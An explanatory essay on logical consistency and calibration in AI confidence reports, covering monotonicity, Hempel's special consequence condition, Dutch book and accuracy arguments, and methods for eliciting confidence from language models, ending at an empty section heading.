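# Logical consistency and calibration in the confidence an AI system reports

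## Probability, entailment and evidence in brief

An AI system that reports how likely a claim is often also reports on logically related claims. A medical model might output one figure for "this patient has bacterial pneumonia" and another for "this patient has pneumonia". Probability theory limits which pairs of figures are consistent. People easily confuse these limits with a separate question, which is how evidence for one claim bears on the claims that follow from it. A single playing card can illustrate the difference.

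### A card from a full deck

Someone draws a card at random from a standard deck of 52 and, before seeing its face, learns that it is black. The probability that it is the ace of spades rises from 1/52 to 1/26, because the ace of spades is one of the 26 black cards. The probability that it is an ace stays at 1/13, because 4 of the 52 cards are aces and 2 of the 26 black cards are aces. Learning that the card is black therefore supports "ace of spades" but not "ace", although the ace of spades must be an ace. Yablo and Fitelson use this case in *When Confirmation Transmits* to show that evidence can support a claim without supporting everything the claim entails.

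Each of the four aces starts with a probability of 1/52. Learning that the card is black doubles the probability of the ace of spades and of the ace of clubs, and reduces that of each red ace to zero, so the total probability of an ace stays at 1/13.

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who knows only what a standard deck contains should have a credence of 1/13 that a card drawn from it is an ace. Credences are *coherent* when a single probability function could have produced all of them. A probability function is anything that obeys three rules, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* gives in full. No probability is below 0. Whatever is true in every possible case has probability 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.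 This addition rule gives "ace" a probability of 4/52, or 1/13, because the card can be any one of four aces, each with probability 1/52.

*Conditional probability* is the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. For any B with a probability above zero,

Pr(A | B) = Pr(A and B) / Pr(B).

The probability that a card is the ace of spades, given that it is black, is (1/52) / (26/52), or 1/26. The probability that it is an ace, given that it is black, is (2/52) / (26/52), or 1/13.

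A *entails* B when B is true in every possible case where A is true. For example, "the card is the ace of spades" entails "the card is an ace". The reverse is not true, because the card might be the ace of hearts. When A entails B, B is called a consequence of A and is usually the weaker claim, meaning that it rules out less.

### Two senses of "confirms"

Learning that the card is black confirms that it is the ace of spades in one sense, because the probability doubles, but not in another, because the card is still almost certainly something else. Rudolf Carnap separated the two senses in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) and named them "firmness" and "increase in firmness" in the second edition (1962). A claim is *firm* on the evidence when its probability given that evidence exceeds some threshold, which most writers put at 1/2 or higher. Evidence *supports* a claim when it raises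 the claim's probability, whatever the resulting level. In *Confirmation Theory*, Maher (2005) calls these absolute and incremental confirmation.

Evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis and still leave it improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* gives the example of a positive test for a very rare disease. Suppose that one person in a thousand has the disease, and that the test detects every case but also gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. A positive result then raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to about 2%. The result supports the hypothesis that the person has the disease and counts against the hypothesis that they don't, yet the second hypothesis is still about 98% probable.

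Ordinary usage does not settle which sense of "confirm" a speaker intends. *Confirmation and Relevance* (Salmon, 1975) gives the example of the statement that experiments have confirmed the special theory of relativity, which could mean that the theory is now very nearly certain or only that some result has made it more credible than it was. Maher doubts that everyday usage matches either sense. When a coin lands heads once, the probability that it will land heads a thousand times running goes up, but nobody would say that the toss confirmed this. On the firmness reading, the fact that it is raining would confirm that triangles have three sides, since that claim is certain on any evidence, and nobody would say that either. A user who reads "the evidence confirms X" in an AI system's answer therefore cannot tell whether X is now likely or has only become less unlikely.

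### Two conditions and four possible answers

*Monotonicity* is the rule that if A entails B, the probability of A is at most the probability of B. It applies to levels of confidence at every moment, both before and after the news about the card. Nobody should be more confident in "ace of spades" than in "ace". The probability of "ace of spades" is 1/52 before the news and 1/26 after it, and both are below 1/13, the probability of "ace".

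The *special consequence condition* is the rule that evidence confirming a claim also confirms every consequence of that claim. Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, proposed it as a test that any acceptable definition of confirmation must pass. He argued that a consequence asserts only all or part of what the original claim asserts, so evidence for the claim must also count for the consequence. This is correct if "confirms" means "makes firm", because by monotonicity everything entailed by a claim above the threshold is also above it. The black card is a counterexample if "confirms" means "supports".

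The condition is Hempel's, though it is sometimes named after Carnap. Carnap showed where it fails and suggested that Hempel had shifted from one sense of "confirms" to the other. The confusion is understandable, since Carnap's book became the standard source on Hempel's conditions, and later textbooks such as Earman and Salmon's *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* took their counterexample from it.

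An AI system could respect monotonicity alone, the special consequence condition alone, both, or neither. The table gives an example of each. The top row has the correct figures for a full deck, rounded, and the figures in the other rows are invented. "Confirms" here means "supports".

| What the system respects | "Ace of spades", before and after "black" | "Ace", before and after "black" |
|---|---|---|
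| Monotonicity only | 0.019, then 0.038 | 0.077, then 0.077 |
| Special consequence only | 0.10, then 0.20 | 0.05, then 0.08 |
| Both | 0.02, then 0.04 | 0.08, then 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.10, then 0.20 | 0.08, then 0.08 |

A system with coherent credences respects monotonicity automatically, and with a full deck it falls in the top row. Such a system must sometimes tell a user that a piece of evidence supports a specific claim but not a vaguer claim that follows from it. This is correct, but it causes some awkwardness in conversation because many people will think it is a mistake.

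A system that respects only the special consequence condition raises its confidence in a claim and in what that claim entails together, but it gives the entailed claim the lower probability. Anyone who used its probabilities as prices would pay more for a ticket that wins on the ace of spades than for one that wins on any ace, although the second ticket wins whenever the first does.

A coherent system can respect both conditions in every case only if "confirms" means "makes firm". A single case may present no problem. The four figures in that row are coherent taken by themselves, though they are not the right ones for a full deck. But "the card is an ace or it is not" follows from "ace of spades", as it follows from everything, and its probability is already 1. As Maher points out, no evidence can raise it. A system that never broke the special consequence condition would have to keep its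 confidence in such trivial truths below 1 so that it could rise, which would make the system incoherent.

A system that is more confident that a playing card is the ace of spades than that it is an ace is simply defective, because the first claim obviously entails the second. Other entailments can be harder to detect, and a system that has not detected one has no reason to keep its two confidence figures in order.

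### Logical omniscience and calibration

The probability rules, applied in full, do not allow that last excuse. Coherence over all claims requires *logical omniscience*, which means being certain of every logical truth and recognizing every entailment. A logically valid sentence must get probability 1, and two logically equivalent sentences must get the same probability, however much work it would take to discover that they are valid or equivalent. No actual reasoner manages this, so it remains an open question what one can fairly ask of a person or a machine instead.

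A system is *calibrated* when, among the claims to which it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out true. A player who reports 1/13 for "ace" on each of 1,300 draws and then sees 100 aces is calibrated on those draws. Calibration is a property of a set of reports, and a system can be calibrated even when the probabilities it gives two related claims are inconsistent.

### Getting a confidence figure out of a model

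To apply any of this to a language model, a researcher first needs a number. Getting one is called *elicitation*, and the result is a *confidence report*, the number or phrase a system gives for how likely a claim is. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) compare the three usual elicitation methods in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*.

The simplest way to get a confidence report from a model is to ask for one. After the model answers a question, the researcher asks it for the probability that the answer is correct and takes the number from the reply.

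Another method uses the model's token probabilities instead of its wording. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and looks up the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. The confidence report is the probability of "True" divided by the sum of the two. If "True" has probability 0.6, "False" has 0.2, and other tokens share the remaining 0.2, the report is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

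The remaining method is repeated sampling, in which the researcher asks the model the same question many times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and counts each group. If 12 of 16 replies name Canberra as the capital of Australia, the confidence in "Canberra" is again 0.75. In SliCK, the version Matta and colleagues use, a language model groups the answers, and refusals and unfinished answers are not counted.

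The three numbers may not agree for a given model and claim, and none of them directly measures what the model believes. Matta and colleagues treat a model's credence as latent, meaning that nobody can read it off the weights, the numerical values set by training. Every method therefore rests on an assumption. Stated numbers and token probabilities are informative only if the model has accurate access to its own uncertainty and can turn it into a figure on the right scale. Sampling does not require the model to assess itself, but it does require the spread of the answers to match the spread of the credence, and there is no general reason why it should. Samples vary because tokens are chosen at random, and the user can adjust how random that choice is through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero the model gives practically the same answer every time, so sampling would yield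 a confidence close to 1 on every question, even though what the model has learned is unchanged.

The reports may also have no coherent credence behind them. Matta and colleagues test whether the reports could have come from a coherent credence, without assuming that one exists.

If a model reports a higher probability for "ace of spades" than for "ace", its credences may be incoherent, or the elicitation may have distorted coherent ones. As a partial test, Matta and colleagues propose rewording the question to see whether the report changes. If the report stays the same and the violation persists, they attribute the incoherence to the model's beliefs. That inference seems a little hasty, since an elicitation method could distort a credence in the same way under every wording. The cause matters less to a user who has only the reports to act on because, as Matta and colleagues note, either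 fault makes the numbers unfit for uses that require coherent probabilities.

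## Why a claim cannot be more probable than what it entails

Suppose a medical model gives a probability of 0.60 to "this patient has bacterial pneumonia" and 0.50 to "this patient has pneumonia". These figures are wrong whatever the patient has, because the first claim entails the second. They violate monotonicity, the rule that a claim cannot be more probable than what it entails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls this rule "No Drop". Its example of a violation is someone who is more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five.

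The rule has a short proof from the probability axioms, but the proof won't persuade anyone who doubts that confidence has to obey those axioms. Philosophers have two main arguments that it does, one about bets and one about accuracy. Both have well-known weaknesses, though some of these matter less for this rule than for the axioms as a whole.

### Proof from the axioms

A patient with pneumonia either has bacterial pneumonia or has only some other kind. These possibilities exclude each other, so the addition rule gives

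Pr(B) = Pr(A and B) + Pr(B and not A).

Because A entails B, "A and B" is true in exactly the cases where A is true. The equation becomes

Pr(B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B and not A).

Probabilities cannot be negative, so Pr(B) is at least Pr(A). The model's figures imply a probability of −0.10 that the patient has only a non-bacterial pneumonia.

The two probabilities are equal when "B and not A" has probability 0. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, apply a stricter test and count a tie as a failure. They can justify this because they chose pairs of claims in which the general claim always covers some extra possibility with a probability above 0. Still, a tie does not break monotonicity. A system that rounds to the nearest 5% will often produce ties from figures that were in the right order, but rounding cannot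 reverse the order.

The rule also holds given any evidence E that has a probability above 0. If A entails B, then "A and E" entails "B and E", so Pr(A and E) is at most Pr(B and E). Dividing both by Pr(E) gives

Pr(A | E) ≤ Pr(B | E).

If a laboratory result raises the probability of bacterial pneumonia to 0.80, the probability of pneumonia must then be at least 0.80. The result need not have raised the probability of pneumonia, which may already have been that high.

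### The betting argument

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s defended the axioms by treating a credence as a price. Suppose a doctor adopts the model's figures and will buy or sell, at a price equal to her credence, a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true. She buys a ticket on A for $0.60 and sells a ticket on B for $0.50, which leaves her $0.10 down. If the patient has bacterial pneumonia, she collects $1 and pays out $1, and if the patient has no pneumonia, neither ticket pays, so in both cases she stays $0.10 down. If the patient has only some other pneumonia, she pays out $1, collects nothing and ends up $1.10 down.

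A *Dutch book* is a set of bets like this one, each fair by a person's own credences, that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows more generally that anyone whose betting prices violate the probability axioms is open to a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that, conversely, no finite set of bets at prices that obey the axioms guarantees a loss. So the doctor can protect herself from a Dutch book by correcting her figures.

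One objection is that the doctor may never meet a clever bookmaker, and can refuse to bet if she does. Another is that the same probabilities could make her money. If she instead sold the ticket on A and bought the ticket on B, she would gain at least $0.10 whatever happened. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book" and asks why a possible sure loss should count against incoherence if a possible sure gain does not count in its favor. His answer is that people should accept favorable bets as well as fair ones. Coherent people will then also take a sure gain when someone offers it, so incoherence has no advantage to offset the risk of a sure loss.

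Another objection is that two bets can be acceptable separately but not together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. This person might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to make both, because losing both would mean walking home. Defenders of the argument usually respond by replacing dollars with units of utility, which has its own difficulties. The objection is serious for the addition rule but less so for monotonicity, which only requires comparing single tickets. Paying more for a ticket on the more specific claim, such as the ace of spades rather than any ace, is a mistake even for someone who never buys both.

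The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* favors treating a Dutch book as a sign that a person's credences could lead her to act in ways that logic alone shows to be worse, by her own standards, than something else she could have done. Few philosophers now treat Dutch book arguments as forecasts that incoherent people will lose money. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, David Christensen goes further and tries to locate the fault in the credences themselves. He compares being more confident of P than of "P or Q", which violates monotonicity, with believing P while disbelieving "P or Q". The usual criticism is that credences make a bet look fair only in combination with preferences, so a Dutch book can show only that the combination is faulty. That seems right, but people combine an AI system's figures with preferences whenever they use them to decide something,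 such as which test to order for a patient.

### The accuracy argument

The other argument starts from a measure of how far a credence is from the truth, and it does not need bets. The most common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The table shows the sum of the scores for A and B, first at the model's original figures and then with both moved to 0.55.

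| What the patient has | Total score at 0.60 and 0.50 | Total score at 0.55 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial pneumonia (A and B true) | 0.41 | 0.405 |
| Only another pneumonia (B true, A false) | 0.61 | 0.505 |
| No pneumonia (both false) | 0.61 | 0.605 |

The second pair of figures is more accurate in every case, so the model could have identified the change as an improvement without any information about the patient.

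Each pair of credences is a point on a square, with A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical. The possible outcomes are the corners (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The corner (1, 0) is impossible because A entails B. The coherent pairs fill the triangle between the three possible corners, and the point (0.60, 0.50) lies just outside it, below the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The total Brier score is the squared distance from the point to the corner that turns out to be true. Moving the point at right angles onto the diagonal, to (0.55, 0.55), lowers the score whichever possible outcome occurs, by 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.005, for the two corners on the diagonal and by more for (0, 1).

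The betting loss measures the same distance. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof of the known result that the largest guaranteed loss per ticket traded equals the size of the smallest adjustment that would restore coherence, where an adjustment's size is the largest change it makes to any one credence. Here the loss is $0.10 on two tickets, or $0.05 per ticket, and the smallest adjustment moves each credence by 0.05.

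De Finetti proved that every incoherent set of credences is beaten in this way under squared-error scores. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extend the theorem to every continuous scoring rule that is *proper*, meaning that people minimize the penalty they expect by reporting their real credence. For any finite list of claims, they prove two things:

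- If a set of credences is incoherent, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible case.
- If a set of credences is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every possible case.

If coherent credences could also be beaten in every case, being beaten would be no argument against incoherent ones.

The argument against assigning 0.60 to a claim and 0.50 to something it entails depends on the scoring rule. Someone with a credence of 0.60 expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 if she reports it honestly and 0.2425 if she reports 0.65, so she does better by being honest. If the penalty is the plain difference instead of its square, she expects 0.48 for honesty and 0.47 for the exaggeration. That rule is improper, and the argument fails under it. A rival pair would have to add up to more than 1.10 to do better when both claims are true, and to less than 1.10 to do better when both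 are false, so no pair can beat the original in every case. The pair 0.55 and 0.55 still ties with the original in those two cases and does better when only the entailed claim is true.

De Finetti and Leonard Savage presented the squared-error result as a game in which a player receives a dollar, names a number for each claim and pays back a penalty once the truth is known. Incoherence still wastes money in this game, and critics such as Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara objected that losing money has no bearing on whether a belief is true. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, gives an argument that doesn't depend on money. He treats a credence as an estimate of a claim's truth value, and an estimate is better the closer it comes. If a baseball player gets five hits, an estimate of three was better than an estimate of two, though neither was right. Joyce then lists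 conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet and proves that, under every such measure, any incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible case. If he is right, incoherence is a defect in how beliefs represent the world, whatever the believer wants or does.

### Objections to the accuracy argument

Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, argues that two of the proof's conditions are implausible and that it fails without them. Most later versions start from proper scoring rules instead. Joyce defended this choice in 2009 by arguing that any coherent set of credences could be the only rational response to some body of evidence. Under an improper rule, some coherent person would expect different credences to be at least as accurate as her own, and could rationally switch to them. Hájek has criticized this defense and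 Richard Pettigrew has supported it. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) weakens the theorem's assumptions by showing that the total penalty need not be a sum of separate penalties for each claim.

Ben Levinstein objects that how much the accuracy of a credence matters can depend on what turns out to be true. Suppose that in the pneumonia example, accuracy about A matters only if the patient has pneumonia, since otherwise nobody cares what kind it would have been. Then no pair of credences beats 0.60 and 0.50 in every case. To do better when the patient has no pneumonia, the credence in B must be below 0.50. But that makes it less accurate when the patient does have pneumonia, so the credence in A would have to compensate by being above 0.60 if the pneumonia is bacterial and below 0.60 if it is not. A defender can reasonably answer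 that how accurate a credence is and how much anyone cares are separate matters, but this is an extra assumption.

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raise a different problem, about evidence. Suppose someone knows a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has a credence of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair that beats these credences under the Brier score changes the figure for heads, the one that matched the evidence. The same is true of the patient if the doctor knows the chance of bacterial pneumonia is 0.60, because every pair that beats 0.60 and 0.50 has a different figure for A. But the doctor's evidence about A is also evidence about B. If the chance of bacterial pneumonia is 0.60, the chance of pneumonia is at least 0.60, so she should keep her figure for A and raise her 0.50 for B, which already conflicted with the evidence.

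The choice of proper score may also matter, because different scores can favor different replacements. If no single alternative does better under all of them, a person might reasonably keep their original credences. For the pneumonia figures, at least, the result is the same under the two best-known scores. Credences of 0.55 and 0.55 also do better in all three cases under the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the credence given to whatever turns out to be true.

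The argument fails if a credence affects the truth of the claim it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary mind reader who rewards one incoherent pair of credences by making it accurate and punishes every other pair. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the argument does not apply in such cases. A doctor's opinion does not change what the patient already has, so the argument still applies to the pneumonia example.

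### Monotonicity without the addition rule

Someone who still rejects the probability axioms can accept monotonicity. The main alternatives to probability theory drop the addition rule but keep monotonicity.

One rival to probability is the theory of *belief functions*. *Uncertainty measures* (2021) defines them by dividing a total weight of 1 among sets of possibilities, whereas probability divides it among single possibilities. Suppose a witness says that a playing card was black but may not have seen it properly. One could put a weight of 0.6 on "black" and the remaining 0.4 on the whole deck, in case the witness saw nothing. The degree of belief in a claim is the total weight on sets that guarantee it. This gives 0.6 to "black", 0 to "red" and 1 to "black or red", so the addition rule fails. Monotonicity still holds, because any set that guarantees a claim also guarantees whatever the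 claim entails.

*Possibility measures* record how far the evidence leaves a claim open. *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) shows how they arise from belief functions when the weighted sets fit inside one another, as "black" fits inside the whole deck. The possibility of a claim is then the total weight on sets compatible with it. "Black" gets 1 and "red" gets 0.4, which add up to more than 1. Monotonicity holds again, since a set compatible with a claim is compatible with everything the claim entails.

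Someone who cannot settle on a single probability function can use *lower probabilities*. The lower probability of a claim is the smallest value that any admissible function gives it. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which between 30 and 50 are red and the rest are black. The lower probability is 0.3 for drawing a red ball and 0.5 for drawing a black one. These add up to 0.8, whereas ordinary probabilities would add up to 1. But a claim's lower probability still cannot exceed that of anything it entails, because every admissible function makes the claim at most as probable as its consequence.

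*Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks* (2014) makes monotonicity one of only three requirements on a measure of plausibility. The others are that the impossible gets the lowest value and the certain gets the highest. All the standard ways of representing uncertainty meet these requirements. *Plausibility Measures* (2013) gives how happy someone would be to learn that a claim is true as an example of a quantity that could violate monotonicity. A person could be happier to learn that she has won the first prize than to learn that she has won a prize. This is no objection to monotonicity, because happiness doesn't measure how likely a claim is.

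The rule also holds in some non-classical logics. The philosopher Robbie Williams has shown that, in one logic where a sentence can be true, false or neither, an accuracy argument based on squared error still requires confidence in a claim to be no higher than confidence in anything it entails.

Monotonicity is a very weak requirement. A system that reported 0.9 for every claim would satisfy it, even though it would give 0.9 both to "this patient has pneumonia" and to "this patient does not have pneumonia".

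### Apparent exceptions

Sometimes a specific claim seems to deserve the higher figure. Usually the two figures do not rest on the same evidence, or the claims do not stand in the relation that they seem to. (Someone who has simply failed to notice an entailment is in a different position.)

Evidence often changes between two reports. Before anyone looks at a card, the probability that it is an ace is 1/13. After someone learns that it is a black ace, the probability that it is the ace of spades is 1/2. These figures are consistent, because the probability of an ace has also risen, to 1. Similarly, a model might report a probability for pneumonia at the start of a conversation and a higher one for bacterial pneumonia after the user pastes in a laboratory result. A fair test would compare figures based on the same information.

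It can be hard to say what counts as the same information for a language model. Dragonevskiy considers a model trained on equal amounts of text by two authors with different writing styles, one of whom always asserts a claim while the other always denies it. The better the model predicts this text, the more its confidence in the claim will depend on the style of the question, because style is evidence about who is writing. The model could report 0.60 for the claim in one style and 0.40 in the other. Similarly, a model could give A 0.60 in one style and B 0.50 in another without a violation within either style. Dragonevskiy does not think this excuses the figures, and he seems to be right. A user's choice of style is not evidence about the patient, so the user still ends up with inconsistent numbers.

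Wording can also suggest more than it says. Many people judge a woman described as a former student activist more likely to be "a bank teller and a feminist" than "a bank teller". Some of them may hear "a bank teller" as "a bank teller who is not a feminist". Being a feminist bank teller does not entail being a non-feminist one, so on that reading it is coherent to give the first description a higher probability. Similarly, listeners often take "Some of the patients recovered" to mean that not all of them did. Adding "and possibly all" removes the ambiguity, as does adding "whether or not she is a feminist" to "a bank teller". If the more specific claim still gets the higher probability after that, the ambiguity does not explain it.

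Other entailments depend on an unstated assumption. "The company will launch the product in March" (A) entails "the company will launch the product in the first quarter" (B) only if March falls in the first quarter of the company's financial year (K). A can therefore be more probable than B by at most Pr(A and not K). Probabilities of 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B are coherent only for someone who gives a probability of at least 0.10 to a March launch that falls outside the first quarter. Once we know from the question that the financial year starts in January, K is part of the evidence, and B must be at least as probable as A.

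## Why evidence for a claim need not support its consequences

Monotonicity does not determine how the probabilities of two related claims change when new evidence arrives. Under Hempel's special consequence condition, evidence that supports a claim also supports its consequences. This fails when support means raising a claim's probability, as the black card example shows. The mistake is easy to miss, and Hempel himself defended the condition with a principle about how probable claims are rather than how their probabilities change.

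### Hempel's list of conditions

Hempel wanted a definition of "confirms" that did not depend on numbers. Before proposing one, he listed conditions that any acceptable definition would have to meet:

- *Entailment condition:* an observation confirms whatever it entails. "This is black" confirms "this is black or grey".
- *Consequence condition:* an observation that confirms each of several claims confirms whatever those claims jointly entail.
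- *Special consequence condition:* an observation that confirms a claim confirms whatever that claim entails.
- *Equivalence condition:* an observation that confirms a claim confirms every logically equivalent claim.
- *Consistency condition:* unless an observation contradicts itself, it is compatible with all the claims it confirms, taken together.

The special consequence condition is the consequence condition applied to a single claim. The equivalence condition follows from it, because equivalent claims entail each other. Hempel argues that a consequence only restates the original claims, but this argument makes the doubtful assumption that evidence for a whole claim is evidence for each of its parts. For example, "The card is the ace of spades" combines a claim about rank with a claim about suit, and learning that the card is black is evidence only about the suit.

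Hempel found the consistency condition harder to defend. A set of measurements can fit several curves that disagree about values nobody has measured, and it is natural to say that the measurements confirm each curve. He kept the condition anyway, partly because it limits how strong a hypothesis a given observation can confirm.

### Why the converse condition fails

Scientists often seem to reason in the opposite direction, from a consequence to a stronger claim. Observations that confirm Kepler's laws of planetary motion also count in favor of Newton's law of gravitation, which entails Kepler's laws together with some further assumptions. Hempel considered a *converse consequence condition*, under which an observation that confirms a claim also confirms every claim that entails it. He proved that adding this condition to his others would let any observation confirm any claim, so observing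 a raven would confirm Hooke's law about the stretching of springs.

1. The observation entails "this is a raven", so it confirms that claim by the entailment condition.
2. "This is a raven and Hooke's law holds" entails "this is a raven", so the observation confirms the longer claim by the converse consequence condition.
3. The longer claim entails Hooke's law, so the observation confirms Hooke's law by the special consequence condition.

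The same steps lead just as well to the denial of Hooke's law.

Huber (2007), in *Hempel's Logic of Confirmation*, gives a shorter proof of this result that does not use the special consequence condition. The observation entails "this is a raven or Hooke's law holds", so by the entailment condition it confirms that statement. Hooke's law entails the same statement, so by the converse condition the observation confirms Hooke's law. Anyone who keeps the entailment condition must therefore reject the converse condition, even if they also reject the special consequence condition. Sprenger (2020), in *Hempel and Confirmation Theory*, instead presents the result as a choice between the special consequence condition and its converse.

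Hempel explained the Newton example by noting that the weaker laws apply the law of gravitation to particular bodies, so observations of those bodies are also instances of the general law. But evidence for a claim does not support every stronger claim that entails it. Sprenger (2008), in *Hempel and the Paradoxes of Confirmation*, gives the example of "there is extraterrestrial life and Kepler's laws hold". This is stronger than Kepler's laws, but few people would say that the orbit of Jupiter confirms it.

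William Barrett argued in 1941 that the special consequence condition is false. He imagined an observation that confirms A, and so confirms "A and B", but is irrelevant to B. Hempel replied in a footnote to his paper that the step from A to "A and B" is illegitimate because it depends on the converse condition. He was right that the step is not valid in general, but Barrett's conclusion is correct if "confirms" means "supports". Gemes gives a simple case in *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation*. Learning that Ken is in Sydney raises the probability of "Ken is in Sydney and the moon is blue", but not the probability of "the moon is blue".

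Barrett accepted that a consequence cannot have a lower degree of confirmation than the claim it follows from. Hempel also replied that anyone who accepts this should accept the special consequence condition, which he took to be the same principle restated for a yes-or-no notion of confirmation. But Barrett's principle, monotonicity, concerns how probable the two claims are, and it doesn't determine whether the evidence raised both probabilities.

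### Carnap's diagnosis

Carnap's explanation in 1950 was that Hempel had shifted between firmness and support. Hempel described evidence that neither confirms nor disconfirms a claim as irrelevant to it, which suggests that he meant support. Yet the special consequence condition is correct only for firmness. If A entails B and is firm on evidence E, with a threshold of t, monotonicity gives

Pr(B | E) ≥ Pr(A | E) > t,

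so B is firm on E too. This works for any threshold.

The table shows how all the conditions fare under each reading, including the converse condition that Hempel rejected.

| Condition | "Confirms" means "makes firm" | "Confirms" means "supports" |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Holds | Holds unless the entailed claim was already certain |
| Consequence | Fails | Fails |
| Special consequence | Holds | Fails |
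| Equivalence | Holds | Holds |
| Consistency | Holds for pairs of claims if the threshold is at least 1/2 | Fails |
| Converse consequence | Fails | Fails |

The entailment condition has an exception for claims that are already certain. Someone who has seen one black raven is certain that black ravens exist, so a second black raven entails that claim but cannot make it more probable. The full consequence condition fails even for firmness because two claims can each be above the threshold while their conjunction is below it. For firmness, the consistency condition holds for pairs of claims because two incompatible claims cannot both have a probability above 1/2. It fails for support because the same measurements can raise the probabilities of several rival curves.

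Carnap had not kept the two concepts apart either. In the preface to his second edition, in 1962, he admitted that the first edition had used "confirms" for increase in firmness, but "confirms more than" and "degree of confirmation" for firmness. Karl Popper had already noticed the problem and used it to argue that Carnap's theory was self-contradictory. Popper's example, which *Confirmation and Relevance* reproduces, is the throw of a die. Learning that the result will be even raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of anything else from 5/6 to 2/3. It therefore confirms "six" and disconfirms "not six", yet "not six" still has the higher degree of confirmation. These results are consistent because the first concerns increase in firmness and the second concerns firmness.

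Hempel did not always mean firmness by "confirms". *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* points out that he took a single black raven to confirm "all ravens are black", though one raven would not normally make that hypothesis more probable than not. Carnap charged that Hempel shifted between the two senses without noticing, and the reply to Barrett looks very much like such a shift.

### How support for a claim can fail to reach its consequences

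When A entails B, the probability of B is the sum of the probabilities of A and of "B and not A". Evidence that supports A therefore fails to support B if it lowers the probability of "B and not A" by at least as much as it raises the probability of A. Learning that the card is black raises the probability of the ace of spades by 1/52 and lowers the combined probability of the other three aces by 1/52, so the probability of an ace stays the same.

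Evidence for a claim can also make a consequence of that claim less probable. In *Confirmation and Relevance*, Salmon reports Carnap's example of a chess tournament with ten players, each equally likely to win.

| | Local | From out of town |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Senior | 2 men | 3 women |

Evidence can support two claims and still count against something that both of them entail. For example, say ten players, five of them women, have equal chances of winning, and someone learns that a woman has won. Five of the ten players are from out of town, but three of the five women are, so the probability that an out-of-towner won rises from 1/2 to 3/5. The probability that a senior won rises by the same amount. Each of these claims entails "an out-of-towner or a senior won". That description fits seven of the ten players but only three of the five women, so its probability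 falls from 7/10 to 3/5.

Salmon suggests a medical example in which evidence supports both "Jones has viral pneumonia" and "Jones has bacterial pneumonia" but counts against "Jones has pneumonia". He finds this difficult to entertain even as an abstract possibility, but it is easier to see if a patient can have both infections. Suppose these are the only two kinds of pneumonia, and that Jones has a 0.3 probability of having both, 0.2 of having only the viral kind, 0.2 of having only the bacterial kind and 0.3 of having neither. A test then rules out his having only one infection and makes the probability 0.6 for both and 0.4 for neither. The probability of viral pneumonia has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, as has that of bacterial pneumonia, while the probability of pneumonia has fallen from 0.7 to 0.6. These are the same figures as in the chess example. If nobody could have both infections, the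 probability of pneumonia would be the sum of the other two and would have to rise with them.

Yablo and Fitelson construct a model in which the failure is about as large as it can be. Evidence raises the probability of one claim from 0.01 to 0.50 and lowers the probability of its consequence from about 0.99 to 0.50. Their model is purely numerical, but the figures would fit a warning light on a machine. Imagine 57,600 machines, none with more than one fault:

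| | All machines | Machines with the light on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless fault | 576 | 450 |
| Dangerous fault | 512 | 449 |
| No fault | 56,512 | 1 |

"This machine has a harmless fault" entails "this machine has no dangerous fault". When the light comes on, the probability of a harmless fault rises from 1% to 50%, but the probability that there is no dangerous fault falls from about 99.1% to 50.1%. The light therefore raises the risk of a dangerous fault from less than 1% to almost 50%. An operator who trusted the special consequence condition would wrongly conclude that, because the light is strong evidence of a harmless fault, it is also evidence that the machine is not dangerous.

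Monotonicity holds in all these examples. A harmless fault, for instance, is never more probable than the absence of a dangerous one. Monotonicity also explains why the failure can hardly get any worse. Suppose the first claim's probability rises by at least 0.5 and its consequence's probability falls by at least 0.5. The claim must then end at 0.5 or above and the consequence at 0.5 or below. Since the claim cannot end up more probable than its consequence, both must end at exactly 0.5, so the claim must have started at 0 and the consequence at 1. But no evidence can raise a probability of 0, so the rise and the fall cannot both reach 0.5.

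### Replies on Hempel's behalf

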